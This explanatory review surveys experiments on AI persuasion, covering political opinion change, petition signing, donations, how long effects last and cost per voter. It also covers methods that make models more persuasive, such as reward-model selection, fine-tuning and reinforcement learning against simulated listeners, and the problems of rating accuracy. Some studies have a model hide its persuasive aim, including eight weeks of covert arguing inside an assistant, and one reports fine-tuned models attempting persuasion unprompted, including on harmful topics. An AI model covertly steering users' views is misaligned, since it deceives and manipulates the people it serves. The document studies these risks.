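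Both of the larger figures could easily reflect how listeners' views affected the model's tactics, rather than how the tactics affected listeners. A model is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the listener has been persuaded, and it can rebut only someone who disagrees. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the figures as causal effects. The near-zero figure for evidence has the same weakness, since a model may cite more numbers to a doubtful listener, which would hide a real benefit. Still, that figure doesn't support the idea that citing evidence was what persuaded people in these conversations.

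Models may also win people over by sounding sure of themselves. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared a model with people who were paid for persuading, as each tried to steer someone's answers in a quiz. The model used more maximizers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and this accounted for part of its advantage.

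Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether confident wording explained the models' lead over expert human persuaders in their 2026 comparison. The models used fewer maximizers, boosters (such as "very") and hedges (such as "perhaps") than the humans did, and adjusting for all three did not reduce their lead, so confident wording doesn't explain it. The two findings may both be right. A quiz question has a correct answer, so a listener who doesn't know it has good reason to go by how certain the other person sounds, but certainty is a poorer guide to policy questions such as whether to cap rents.

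### Why the results differ from what research on people suggested

Many researchers expected facts to be unpersuasive in politics. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people judge evidence by whether it suits their political group, so facts that contradict their side should have little effect. This view encouraged research on storytelling, moral reframing and deep canvassing, which try to work with people's identities and values. Some of that research succeeded. In a 2016 field experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that reflective doorstep conversations with canvassers durably reduced prejudice against transgender people.

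Other research had already suggested, to the contrary, that evidence persuades people. Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that new information moves people of all political views in roughly the same direction. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that when a model talked with people and offered evidence against a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief weakened for at least two months. The British results support this side of the dispute.

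It is unclear why stories and listening did so little for the models. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025), the AI researcher Jillian Fisher calls it an open question why listing facts works for chatbots and not for humans, but she suspects that people see humans as more fallible. The 2026 comparison with expert persuaders counts against that explanation, because making more factual claims was associated with more persuasion among the human persuaders too.

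A second explanation is that models are bad at making personal appeals. The storytelling prompt told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, but no such person existed, and listeners who know they are talking to a chatbot may well suspect that. Feeling understood may also mean less to people when the listener is a program. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their 2025 results apply to these strategies only when models use them.

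That explanation may be incomplete, because stories and listening did not work better than facts for people. In the 2026 comparison, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points. But the persuaders chose their own methods and described them afterwards, so this evidence is also correlational. They were also typing to strangers, so they could not use their voices or facial expressions to help tell a story.

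Deep canvassing may have done poorly in the British conversations simply because some people left before the model made its case. The model was told to draw out the person's views before offering any argument, and the average conversation lasted only seven turns. Broockman and Kalla's canvassers spoke with people face to face and were trying to reduce a prejudice, and being heard may do more to reduce a prejudice than to change an opinion about rail funding. The British results are a good reason not to have a chatbot imitate deep canvassing in a short policy discussion, but they give campaigns little reason to change how their volunteers canvass door to door.

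## Changing opinions and prompting action

A campaign usually wants people to act as well as agree, whether by voting, signing petitions, giving money or attending meetings. Suppose a tenant talks with a chatbot that argues for a cap on private rents, and her agreement with the cap rises from 50 to 65 on the 100-point scale. Her opinion has changed, and if she also says she would sign a petition for the cap, she has formed an intention. She has acted only when she signs and submits the petition.

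The political experiments described so far mostly measured opinions and intentions, such as how likely people were to vote. People often fail to do what they intend. They can also act without changing their minds, if they already agreed and only needed someone to ask.

### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues recorded actions in their 2026 petition study, which included the test of an emotional strategy described above. Across the two experiments, 14,779 people gave 17,950 responses. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to get a signature without revealing that aim. The control group talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations averaged seven minutes.

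The researchers then asked people whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate page and enter their name and email address, which meant agreeing to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

Talking with the persuading model raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Better strategies may explain part of the difference between the experiments, but not all of it, because the effect of the information prompt, which both experiments used, rose from about 12 points to 16.2. The second experiment also used newer models and some different petitions.

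Effects on more demanding actions were small. In the first experiment, people could give part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4 to the organization behind the petition, and those who had talked with the persuading model gave 8 pence more. They could also raise money for the organization by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with the model clicked 2.3 more times on average, but this effect was no longer statistically clear when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

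### What changes opinions and what gets signatures

The table shows how each of the eight strategies in the second experiment affected signing.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the seven strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
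| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

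The overall effect of 19.7 points implies that the four strategies shown with a range averaged about 19 points. Issue information, which is the information prompt, was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective of the eight at getting signatures.

Facts about the issue gave the model an advantage in changing opinions but not in getting signatures. The information prompt still raised signing by 16.2 points, about four-fifths of the average for the other strategies. In the first experiment, it did about as well as randomly generated prompts (12 points compared with 13).

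People's ratings of how much they had learned fit this pattern. In both experiments, the versions of the conversation that people said taught them more also changed their opinions of the petition more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between self-rated learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

Hackenburg and colleagues also directly compared the effects on opinions with the effects on signing. The correlation between them was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. There are too few data points to conclude that the two effects are unrelated. By the standard formula, the 95% interval for the second correlation is about −0.6 to 0.8. But the results give no reason to assume that the strategy that changes opinions most will also get the most signatures.

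Opinions also changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supporters had little room to move up the opinion scale, but a check by the researchers indicated that this did not explain the difference. Someone who already favors a rent cap has little need for more facts about rents, but may well sign if a conversation gets her to decide when and how to do it. A study that measured only opinions would miss the extra signatures from supporters.

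### Donations and professional canvassers

The 2026 comparison of models with elite debaters and other skilled persuaders ended with an experiment on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants each had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with a model discussing something non-political. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

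Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking with Claude than after talking with a canvasser, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

Claude was told to use impact information, which here meant concrete facts about what a donation pays for. So information about the action itself can accompany a large effect on behavior. But the experiment can't show that this kind of information caused Claude's lead, because Claude used no other strategy.

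Participants' ratings don't settle the matter either. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven psychological effects the researchers asked about. The largest gap was on making a concrete plan, which was not part of Claude's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

The stakes were also low. People may be more willing to donate some of a £1 bonus than to agree to a large or regular donation from their own income.

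### How long the effects last

A signature counts even if the signer loses interest the next day, but a changed opinion has to last until the person votes or acts on it. A month after the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 British study, GPT-4o's effect was 36% of its original size for the first round of conversations and 42% for the second. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, about a third of the effect remained at follow-up.

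Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that more of the effect lasted. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that immigrants in the United States illegally should qualify for lower in-state college tuition. Averaged over three related questions on a five-point scale, the effect was 0.363 points right after the conversation and 0.206 five weeks later, or 57% of the original. The effect on the share of people who supported the tuition policy faded more, from about 13 percentage points to about 5, or 38% of the original.

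Other participants in this experiment watched a three-minute video in which a teacher talked about his undocumented students. The video's effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196, almost the same rate of decline as for conversation.

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 comparison with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 participants from its three political experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not published a plan for this follow-up in advance.

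The studies suggest that most of the effect disappears early and a small part lasts. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only 1% would remain after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). The 2026 follow-up found that about 14% remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but a constant monthly rate of loss would fit the results poorly.

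About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time.

### Whether people would have these conversations unpaid

The researchers paid the participants in all these experiments. Once a conversation had started, people seemed willing to continue; the British participants in 2025 went beyond the two turns required for payment. Getting people to start a conversation without pay may be much harder.

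Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost a campaign to persuade voters with a chatbot. They advertised a political chatbot on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company, first with no reward and then offering $1 for taking part. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. To convert the cost per conversation into a cost per persuaded voter, they assumed that each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, or one extra supporter for every 20 conversations.

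| How the conversation starts | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. That result depends heavily on their assumption that chatbots would be as effective in real life as in experiments, while video advertisements would be only 1% as effective as in experiments. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, a video advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 percentage points. At the researchers' price of 5 cents per view, that comes to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures.

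The low response to the Meta advertisements is better established. Of the 8,253 people who saw the version with a reward, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Multiplying that share by the assumed 5-point effect gives an average effect of about 0.044 percentage points per person who saw the advertisement. A video advertisement achieves 0.05 percentage points even under the pessimistic 1% assumption.

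Newer models are more persuasive. In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that models outperformed campaign advertisements, whereas the 2025 study had found them about equal. Even a chatbot with twice the effect would reach only the few people who respond.

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade its existing users without recruiting anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks without any persuasion and then for another eight weeks. During those eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had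 a single, openly persuasive conversation about the subject at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In an imagined referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have an effect of 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have an effect of 21 points.

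One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the assistant, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned it. That share would probably be higher in real life, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

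Lack of exposure was only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that the hidden arguments moved the people who received them by only 0.068 standard deviations. Those arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their small effect fits the evidence that persuasion depends on how much information people receive.

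The assistant could have raised the subject more often, but users in the hidden-persuasion group already rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

People could also start political conversations themselves, but few seem to. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote.

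The field experiment may still understate what a determined company could achieve. It covered one issue, and the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained. They also did not train the models to be more persuasive.

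## Training a model to persuade, compared with size and personalization

Developers can prompt a finished model to argue in a particular way, or they can use persuasion post-training to make it more persuasive. Persuasion post-training means either training the model further or using a trained scorer to select its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one method of each kind in their 2025 British experiments. In the first, a model learned to imitate conversations that had persuaded people. In the second, a model drafted several replies and a scorer picked the one it rated most persuasive.

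The tests included open models, which anyone can download and modify. If these methods can make a small open model highly persuasive, a group with little money could run one without the safeguards that companies build into their own systems.

### Imitating conversations and choosing among drafts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples so that it imitates them. The researchers took their examples from the first British experiment. They left out conversations with the six weakest models and ranked the rest by how much more people ended up agreeing than expected. Suppose a tenant first rates a rent cap at 40, and people with her starting opinion, age and politics usually end at 48. If she ends at 63, she is 15 points higher than expected. The researchers kept the top quarter and trained the open models on about 9,000 of those conversations.

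The other method used a reward model, which scores each candidate reply by how much it is likely to change the listener's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations. They cut each conversation off at several points and trained the model to predict from the part so far how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the later experiments, they used best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates: the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

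The second experiment tested two open Llama 3.1 models with fine-tuning, with the reward model, with both and with neither. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and the larger has 405 billion. Averaged over both sizes, the reward model added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% interval from 1.89 to 2.75. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69, so it may have had no effect. Using both methods was hardly better than using the reward model alone.

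The researchers could not fine-tune most of the company-trained models, such as GPT-4.5, but they could use the reward model to choose among those models' replies.

| Model | Candidates per reply | Effect without reward model | Effect with reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
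| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The average gain for company-trained models was 0.63 points (interval 0.21 to 1.05). Nearly all of the gain came from the third experiment, which used 20 candidates. In the second experiment, the average change was −0.08 points.

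### Where the 51% comes from

Hackenburg and colleagues write in their abstract that post-training boosted persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This matches the first row of the table (8.97 ÷ 5.93 = 1.51), where the model with the lowest starting score made the largest relative gain. (With fine-tuning as well as the reward model, the same model reached 9.07 points, a gain of 53%.) The same calculation gives 28% for the larger Llama and about 6% for the average company-trained model.

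The rise from about 6 to 9 points is still large. With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It was also more persuasive than the 405-billion-parameter Llama without one, which took about 50 times as much computing power to train.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. The experiment only partly supports this, because the small model wrote the replies but a version of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, chose them. Someone without access to such data or to a strong model to choose replies might gain much less.

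### The arithmetic of selection

A reward model that only chooses among drafts cannot improve on the best draft it receives. How much it adds depends on how well it can tell the drafts apart and on how much they differ. If the drafts' true effects and their scores both follow a bell curve, the expected gain from one choice is roughly:

gain = r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, and s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, in points. The last term, m, is how far the highest of k random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20.

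The formula includes the correlation because the reward model picks the draft with the highest score, which may not be the most persuasive one. The gain rises from zero at r = 0, where the pick is effectively random, to the best draft's full advantage at r = 1.

Suppose, with made-up values, that a model arguing for a rent cap writes 12 replies to the tenant. The standard deviation of her final opinion across the replies she could read is 1 point, and the replies' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with their effects on her opinion. Sending the highest-scoring reply instead of a random one then gains an average of 0.3 × 1 × 1.63 = 0.49 points, where 1.63 is the expected maximum of 12 draws from a standard normal distribution. These gains may add up over several turns.

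Now suppose another model writes 12 nearly identical replies, with a spread of only 0.25 points. Using the same scorer to choose among them gains 0.3 × 0.25 × 1.63 = 0.12 points. The gain would rise to only 0.14 points with 20 replies and 0.19 with 100, for which m is about 2.51.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why company-trained models gained less. Companies train their models to answer consistently, so there may be less variation for a reward model to use. A rough check is to divide each measured gain by m, which leaves r × s. The result is 2.32 ÷ 1.63 = 1.42 for the open models and 0.80 ÷ 1.87 = 0.43, about 30% as much, for the company-trained models in the third experiment.

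The calculation doesn't show whether the company-trained models had a smaller spread or the reward model judged their replies less well. The results for GPT-4o suggest a smaller spread. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and much of its training data came from GPT-4o's conversations, so it should have judged GPT-4o's replies at least as well as other models' replies. Yet the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gained almost nothing from using it.

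The researchers also deliberately limited the variation among candidates. All the candidates for a given reply followed the same persuasion prompt, so the reward model never chose between, say, a reply full of facts and one that told a story. The researchers therefore expect a reward model that chooses across prompts to do better.

### Why imitation did so little

A similar calculation may explain the weak result for fine-tuning. The study's standard errors imply that people's final opinions typically differed by about 15 points from what their starting opinions predicted. Most of that variation is unrelated to the quality of the conversation. The tenant who finished at 63 may have heard an excellent argument or may have been in an agreeable mood.

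If the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 points, and people's unexpected movement has one of 15, the correlation between the two is only 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. On a bell curve, the top quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the quarter of conversations with the most unexpected movement would be only 0.2 × 3 × 1.27 = 0.76 points more persuasive than the pool's average. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain no more than that over the average conversation.

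The reward model learned from equally noisy answers, but it saw successful and unsuccessful conversations together and could learn what distinguished them. The fine-tuned models saw only the chosen ones, and they copied whatever those contained, whether or not it had persuaded anyone. (The two methods also had opposite effects on accuracy, with fine-tuning raising it and the reward model lowering it slightly.)

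Fine-tuning can still change whether a model tries to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on harmless persuasive material attempted persuasion more often without being asked, on most kinds of topics, including clearly harmful ones. The study measured attempts, so it doesn't conflict with the British finding that fine-tuned models were hardly more persuasive.

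### Size and developer training

The table compares persuasion post-training with the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

| Change | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
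| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Reward model, company-trained models | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |

The study measures a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Across 17 models without persuasion post-training, the persuasive effect rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. For the first experiment, the fitted line is:

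effect = 1.39 + 1.59 × log₁₀(computing power)

Computing power is measured in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The smallest model, at 7.2 units, has a predicted effect of 2.8 points, well above the measured 1.24. GPT-4o, at about 38,100 units, has a predicted effect of 8.7 points, close to the measured 8.43.

The clearest evidence on size comes from the open models, because the researchers gave them all the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points among these models (interval 1.42 to 2.25). The gains may shrink at larger sizes. In the first experiment, the Llama with 70 billion parameters was 2.71 points more persuasive than the one with 8 billion, but going from 70 to 405 billion added only 0.75. Each of these effects has a margin of error between 0.6 and 1.2 points, so the slowdown is not certain.

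Among company-trained models, size had no clear relationship with persuasion. A tenfold increase was associated with an estimated gain of 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Grok-3 had the highest estimated computing power in the study but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. The companies had not published their figures, so these comparisons rely on outside estimates. The study's tables give two values for GPT-4o, 38,100 and 153,000 units, a fourfold difference that corresponds to about one point of persuasion on the fitted line.

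Newer models from different companies also differ in persuasiveness. In the American experiments by Chen and colleagues, Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in November 2025, as it had been in August. The four models tested in November ranked in broadly similar order on immigration and the minimum wage, so the differences are less likely to have come from one unusual topic.

The biggest gain in the table, 3.50 points, came from OpenAI's ordinary work on GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions of the model as equal in size and attribute the gain to a change in post-training. Their fitted line predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundred times as much computing power. The comparison depends on their assumption about size, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. It gives no reason to think OpenAI was training the model to persuade. A company that trains a chatbot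 to give fuller, more detailed answers could make it more persuasive by accident.

### Personalization

Personalization means giving a model information about the listener, such as age, party or reasons for an opinion. Many people worry that campaigns could use such data to find the argument that works best on each voter. Some earlier experiments found that personalization had large effects, while others found little or none.

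The British experiments tested personalization in three ways. In the simplest, the prompt included the person's initial rating and written explanation. In the second, the fine-tuning examples included these details and nine other facts, such as gender, education and trust in AI. In the third, the reward model also received the personal information when it scored replies.

No method added as much as one point. The two largest estimates, 0.89 and 0.94, came from open models with the reward model. But in the third experiment, personalization added 0.35 points with the reward model and 0.77 without it, so the results don't show that any one method is best.

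Personalization can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. If the same evidence about rents is the most persuasive for both a young tenant and a retired homeowner, knowing which of them is listening doesn't help. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalization as support for theories that people differ little in which arguments persuade them most.

Another likely reason is that every conversation was already somewhat personal, because even a model without the extra information could respond to what the participant wrote. The experiments therefore measured what a short profile adds to a conversation, which may be less than it would add to an advertisement or a letter. They also used only a few survey answers, so they provide little evidence about what a company could do with years of someone's private messages.

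A gain of 0.43 points is small, but adding a few lines to a prompt takes little effort, so a campaign that already had the data would have little reason to leave the data out.

### Reinforcement learning with simulated listeners

Best-of-k selection leaves the persuading model unchanged, and whoever runs it must pay to generate drafts that nobody reads. Reinforcement learning changes the model by giving each reply a numerical reward and making the kinds of reply that earn higher rewards more likely. This takes so many replies that paying people to listen to them all would be expensive, so researchers often use a second language model as the listener, whether the goal is to change an opinion or win a simulated vote.

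Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters in this way. It argued for claims taken from debate websites and similar collections. The listener, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gave its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the persuader's reward was the movement toward the claim. Training raised the average movement over three rounds of messages from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

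The trained model was also more persuasive with two listeners not used in its training. Movement rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points with a Mistral model as the listener, and from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen model. This suggests that the persuader had learned more than how to persuade one particular listener. With the original listener, it remained far behind the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which moved that listener by 1.27 points without any such training.

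These figures also depend heavily on which model simulates the listener. Before training, the same persuader moved the Mistral listener 1.13 points more than the Llama listener, over six times the 0.17 points that training added with the Llama listener. Forty-five people read transcripts and judged the simulated listener's changes of opinion to be reasonable on the whole, but this is a much weaker test than having the trained model persuade people.

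Later work gives the persuader more detailed feedback, because a reward that comes only at the end of a conversation does little to show which message helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), researchers built a simulated listener whose beliefs they could read after every turn, and they rewarded the persuader for each change in them. The listener fully accepted the persuader's position 16.7 percentage points more often than with the best training that rewarded only the outcome. The advantage depended on giving the turn-by-turn reward a moderate weight.

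### Whether the gains carry over to people

A model trained by reinforcement learning to persuade a simulated listener will learn to use whatever arguments work on that listener, including any that would not work on a person.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary language models acting as listeners can be swayed by repetition. The study compared advanced persuaders, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a program that only repeated one sentence stating that the claim was true or false. The program ranked second of six persuaders when the listener was a language model, and first when the listener's prompt also included a map of related beliefs.

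In one conversation, the listener began with almost no belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet (0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT-5 argued with the listener for four turns and left that belief at 0.03, while the trivial program raised it to 0.92. A model trained to persuade that listener could earn a high reward by repeating itself.

Simulated listeners also respond to different qualities in an argument than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used discussions from an online forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. Humans and models agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. The models also favored surface formatting, while people responded more to new content and assertive language.

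Training on such a listener might therefore produce a model that relies heavily on its sources' authority, which could make it less persuasive to people. Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes of opinion, both in their own 32 conversations and in 750 from an earlier study. Both results are correlational, so they don't show that citing authorities makes arguments less persuasive, but they are a reason for caution about the simulation.

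Better simulations may reduce the problem. Moore and colleagues built a listener that tracks several connected beliefs and adjusts them a little after each argument. The trivial program came last with this listener. The listener's behavior scored 81 out of 100 for how human it looked, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary language model, but GPT-5.4 gave these scores. The new listener was hardly better than the ordinary model at matching the beliefs that real people ended up with (average errors of 0.143 and 0.145).

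*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instead trained simulated listeners to follow mathematical models of how people update their beliefs. A listener received a higher reward the closer its final belief came to the one the mathematical model predicted. This makes the listener more realistic only to the extent that the mathematical model describes real people.

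None of these studies shows that a persuader trained on simulated listeners becomes more persuasive to people, and Moore and colleagues leave that question to future work. The evidence for the British reward model is much stronger because researchers trained it on real people's changes of opinion and then tested it on thousands of new conversations with people.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to versions of the same model from before or after training. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) used a similar design. Participants read political arguments that a model wrote after different stages of training, including fine-tuning on persuasive texts and then preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of more and less persuasive texts. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning with simulated listeners would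 directly test whether the gains from that kind of training carry over to human readers.

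## What counts as an accurate political claim, and how it is checked

An invented statistic adds as much to information density as a correct one, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately. Measuring accuracy is harder than counting claims because an argument can mislead people without containing false statements.

### False, unverifiable, misleading or a matter of opinion

If a model arguing for a cap on private rents writes that rents in a city rose by 45% last year, when they rose by 20%, the claim is false because it conflicts with the evidence. Some false claims used to be true. For example, a model that learned from older text may describe a law as still in force after parliament has repealed it.

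An unverifiable claim is worded as a fact, but nobody can check it. "I was chatting online with a nurse who has moved three times in four years" gives no name or date, so no record could confirm or refute it. Predictions such as "Rents will double by 2040" are also unverifiable when the model makes them.

A misleading claim is true but encourages a false conclusion. "Rents in the next city have fallen since it introduced a cap" may be true, but if rents fell just as much in cities without a cap, the listener will probably conclude wrongly that the cap caused the fall.

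"It is wrong for landlords to profit from a shortage" is an opinion. Evidence about landlords' profits may affect whether people agree with it, but can't prove it true or false.

Many political statements are hard to classify as fact or opinion. "The rent cap has been a success" sounds like an opinion, but most listeners would take it to mean that rents fell or that tenants were better off. A fact-checker can skip the statement or check the factual claims it seems to imply. The two main studies of persuasion by language models handled such statements differently, so their accuracy scores don't measure quite the same thing.

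### Rating each claim separately

In their 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked accuracy in two steps. GPT-4o first listed the fact-checkable claims in each message. The researchers told it to find every claim except those that were very obvious or commonly known, and to include any place, date, source or qualification needed to check each claim out of context. "Rents here rose by 20% last year" should therefore have become a claim that named the city and the year.

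A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), citing sources and giving a short reason for the score. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

The average score of the 466,769 claims was 77, and 81% of them scored above 50, which counted as accurate. These two figures can differ a good deal, because in the percentage a half-true claim that scores 55 counts the same as one that is entirely correct. For example, if five claims score 100, 90, 60, 55 and 10, their average is 63, but 80% of them count as accurate.

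The study also reports that 16% of claims were inaccurate on average, rather than the 19% implied by the overall figure, probably because some of its calculations average the share of accurate claims in each conversation. Suppose one conversation has 2 claims, both accurate, and another has 20 claims, of which 14 are accurate. The average of the two shares (100% and 70%) is 85%, but only 16 of the 22 claims, or 73%, are accurate. Averaging by conversation gives a higher accuracy figure when conversations with more claims are less accurate.

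The rating instructions had no option for claims that nobody can check. The rating model had to give a number even to the story about the nurse, and a score of exactly 50 would have counted it as inaccurate. The 19% therefore probably includes some claims that are unverifiable rather than false. Excluding common knowledge also removed many obviously true claims, so the share of accurate statements among everything factual the models wrote may be higher than 81%.

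The ratings can also err in the other direction, since a true but misleading claim can score 100. The rating model received each claim without the rest of the argument, so it was unlikely to detect what the conversation left out.

### Rating whole passages

For Lin and colleagues' election experiments, a web-searching model from Perplexity AI rated the accuracy of passages from the chatbots' messages in context, on a scale from 0 to 100, without first separating facts from opinions. In the American experiment, they used a regression to estimate that average accuracy was about 71 for a chatbot's first message and rose by 5.6 points with each later message. That average combines the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots, whose accuracy differed considerably.

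The published examples show how much these scores can depend on something other than truth. One passage, though, scored low for an ordinary factual error, as expected. It stated that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for government health insurance covering everyone, and it scored 25 because she had dropped that position by her 2024 campaign.

Another passage praised Harris as transparent, ethical and respectful of the law, and contrasted her with Trump. It scored 0, lower than the passage with the factual error. The rating model's explanation called the passage subjective and heavily biased, making it "difficult to assess its factual accuracy". If accuracy is difficult to assess, the appropriate result is no score, since 0 was supposed to mean completely inaccurate. (A passage praising Trump's integrity also scored 0, for bias as well as inaccuracy.)

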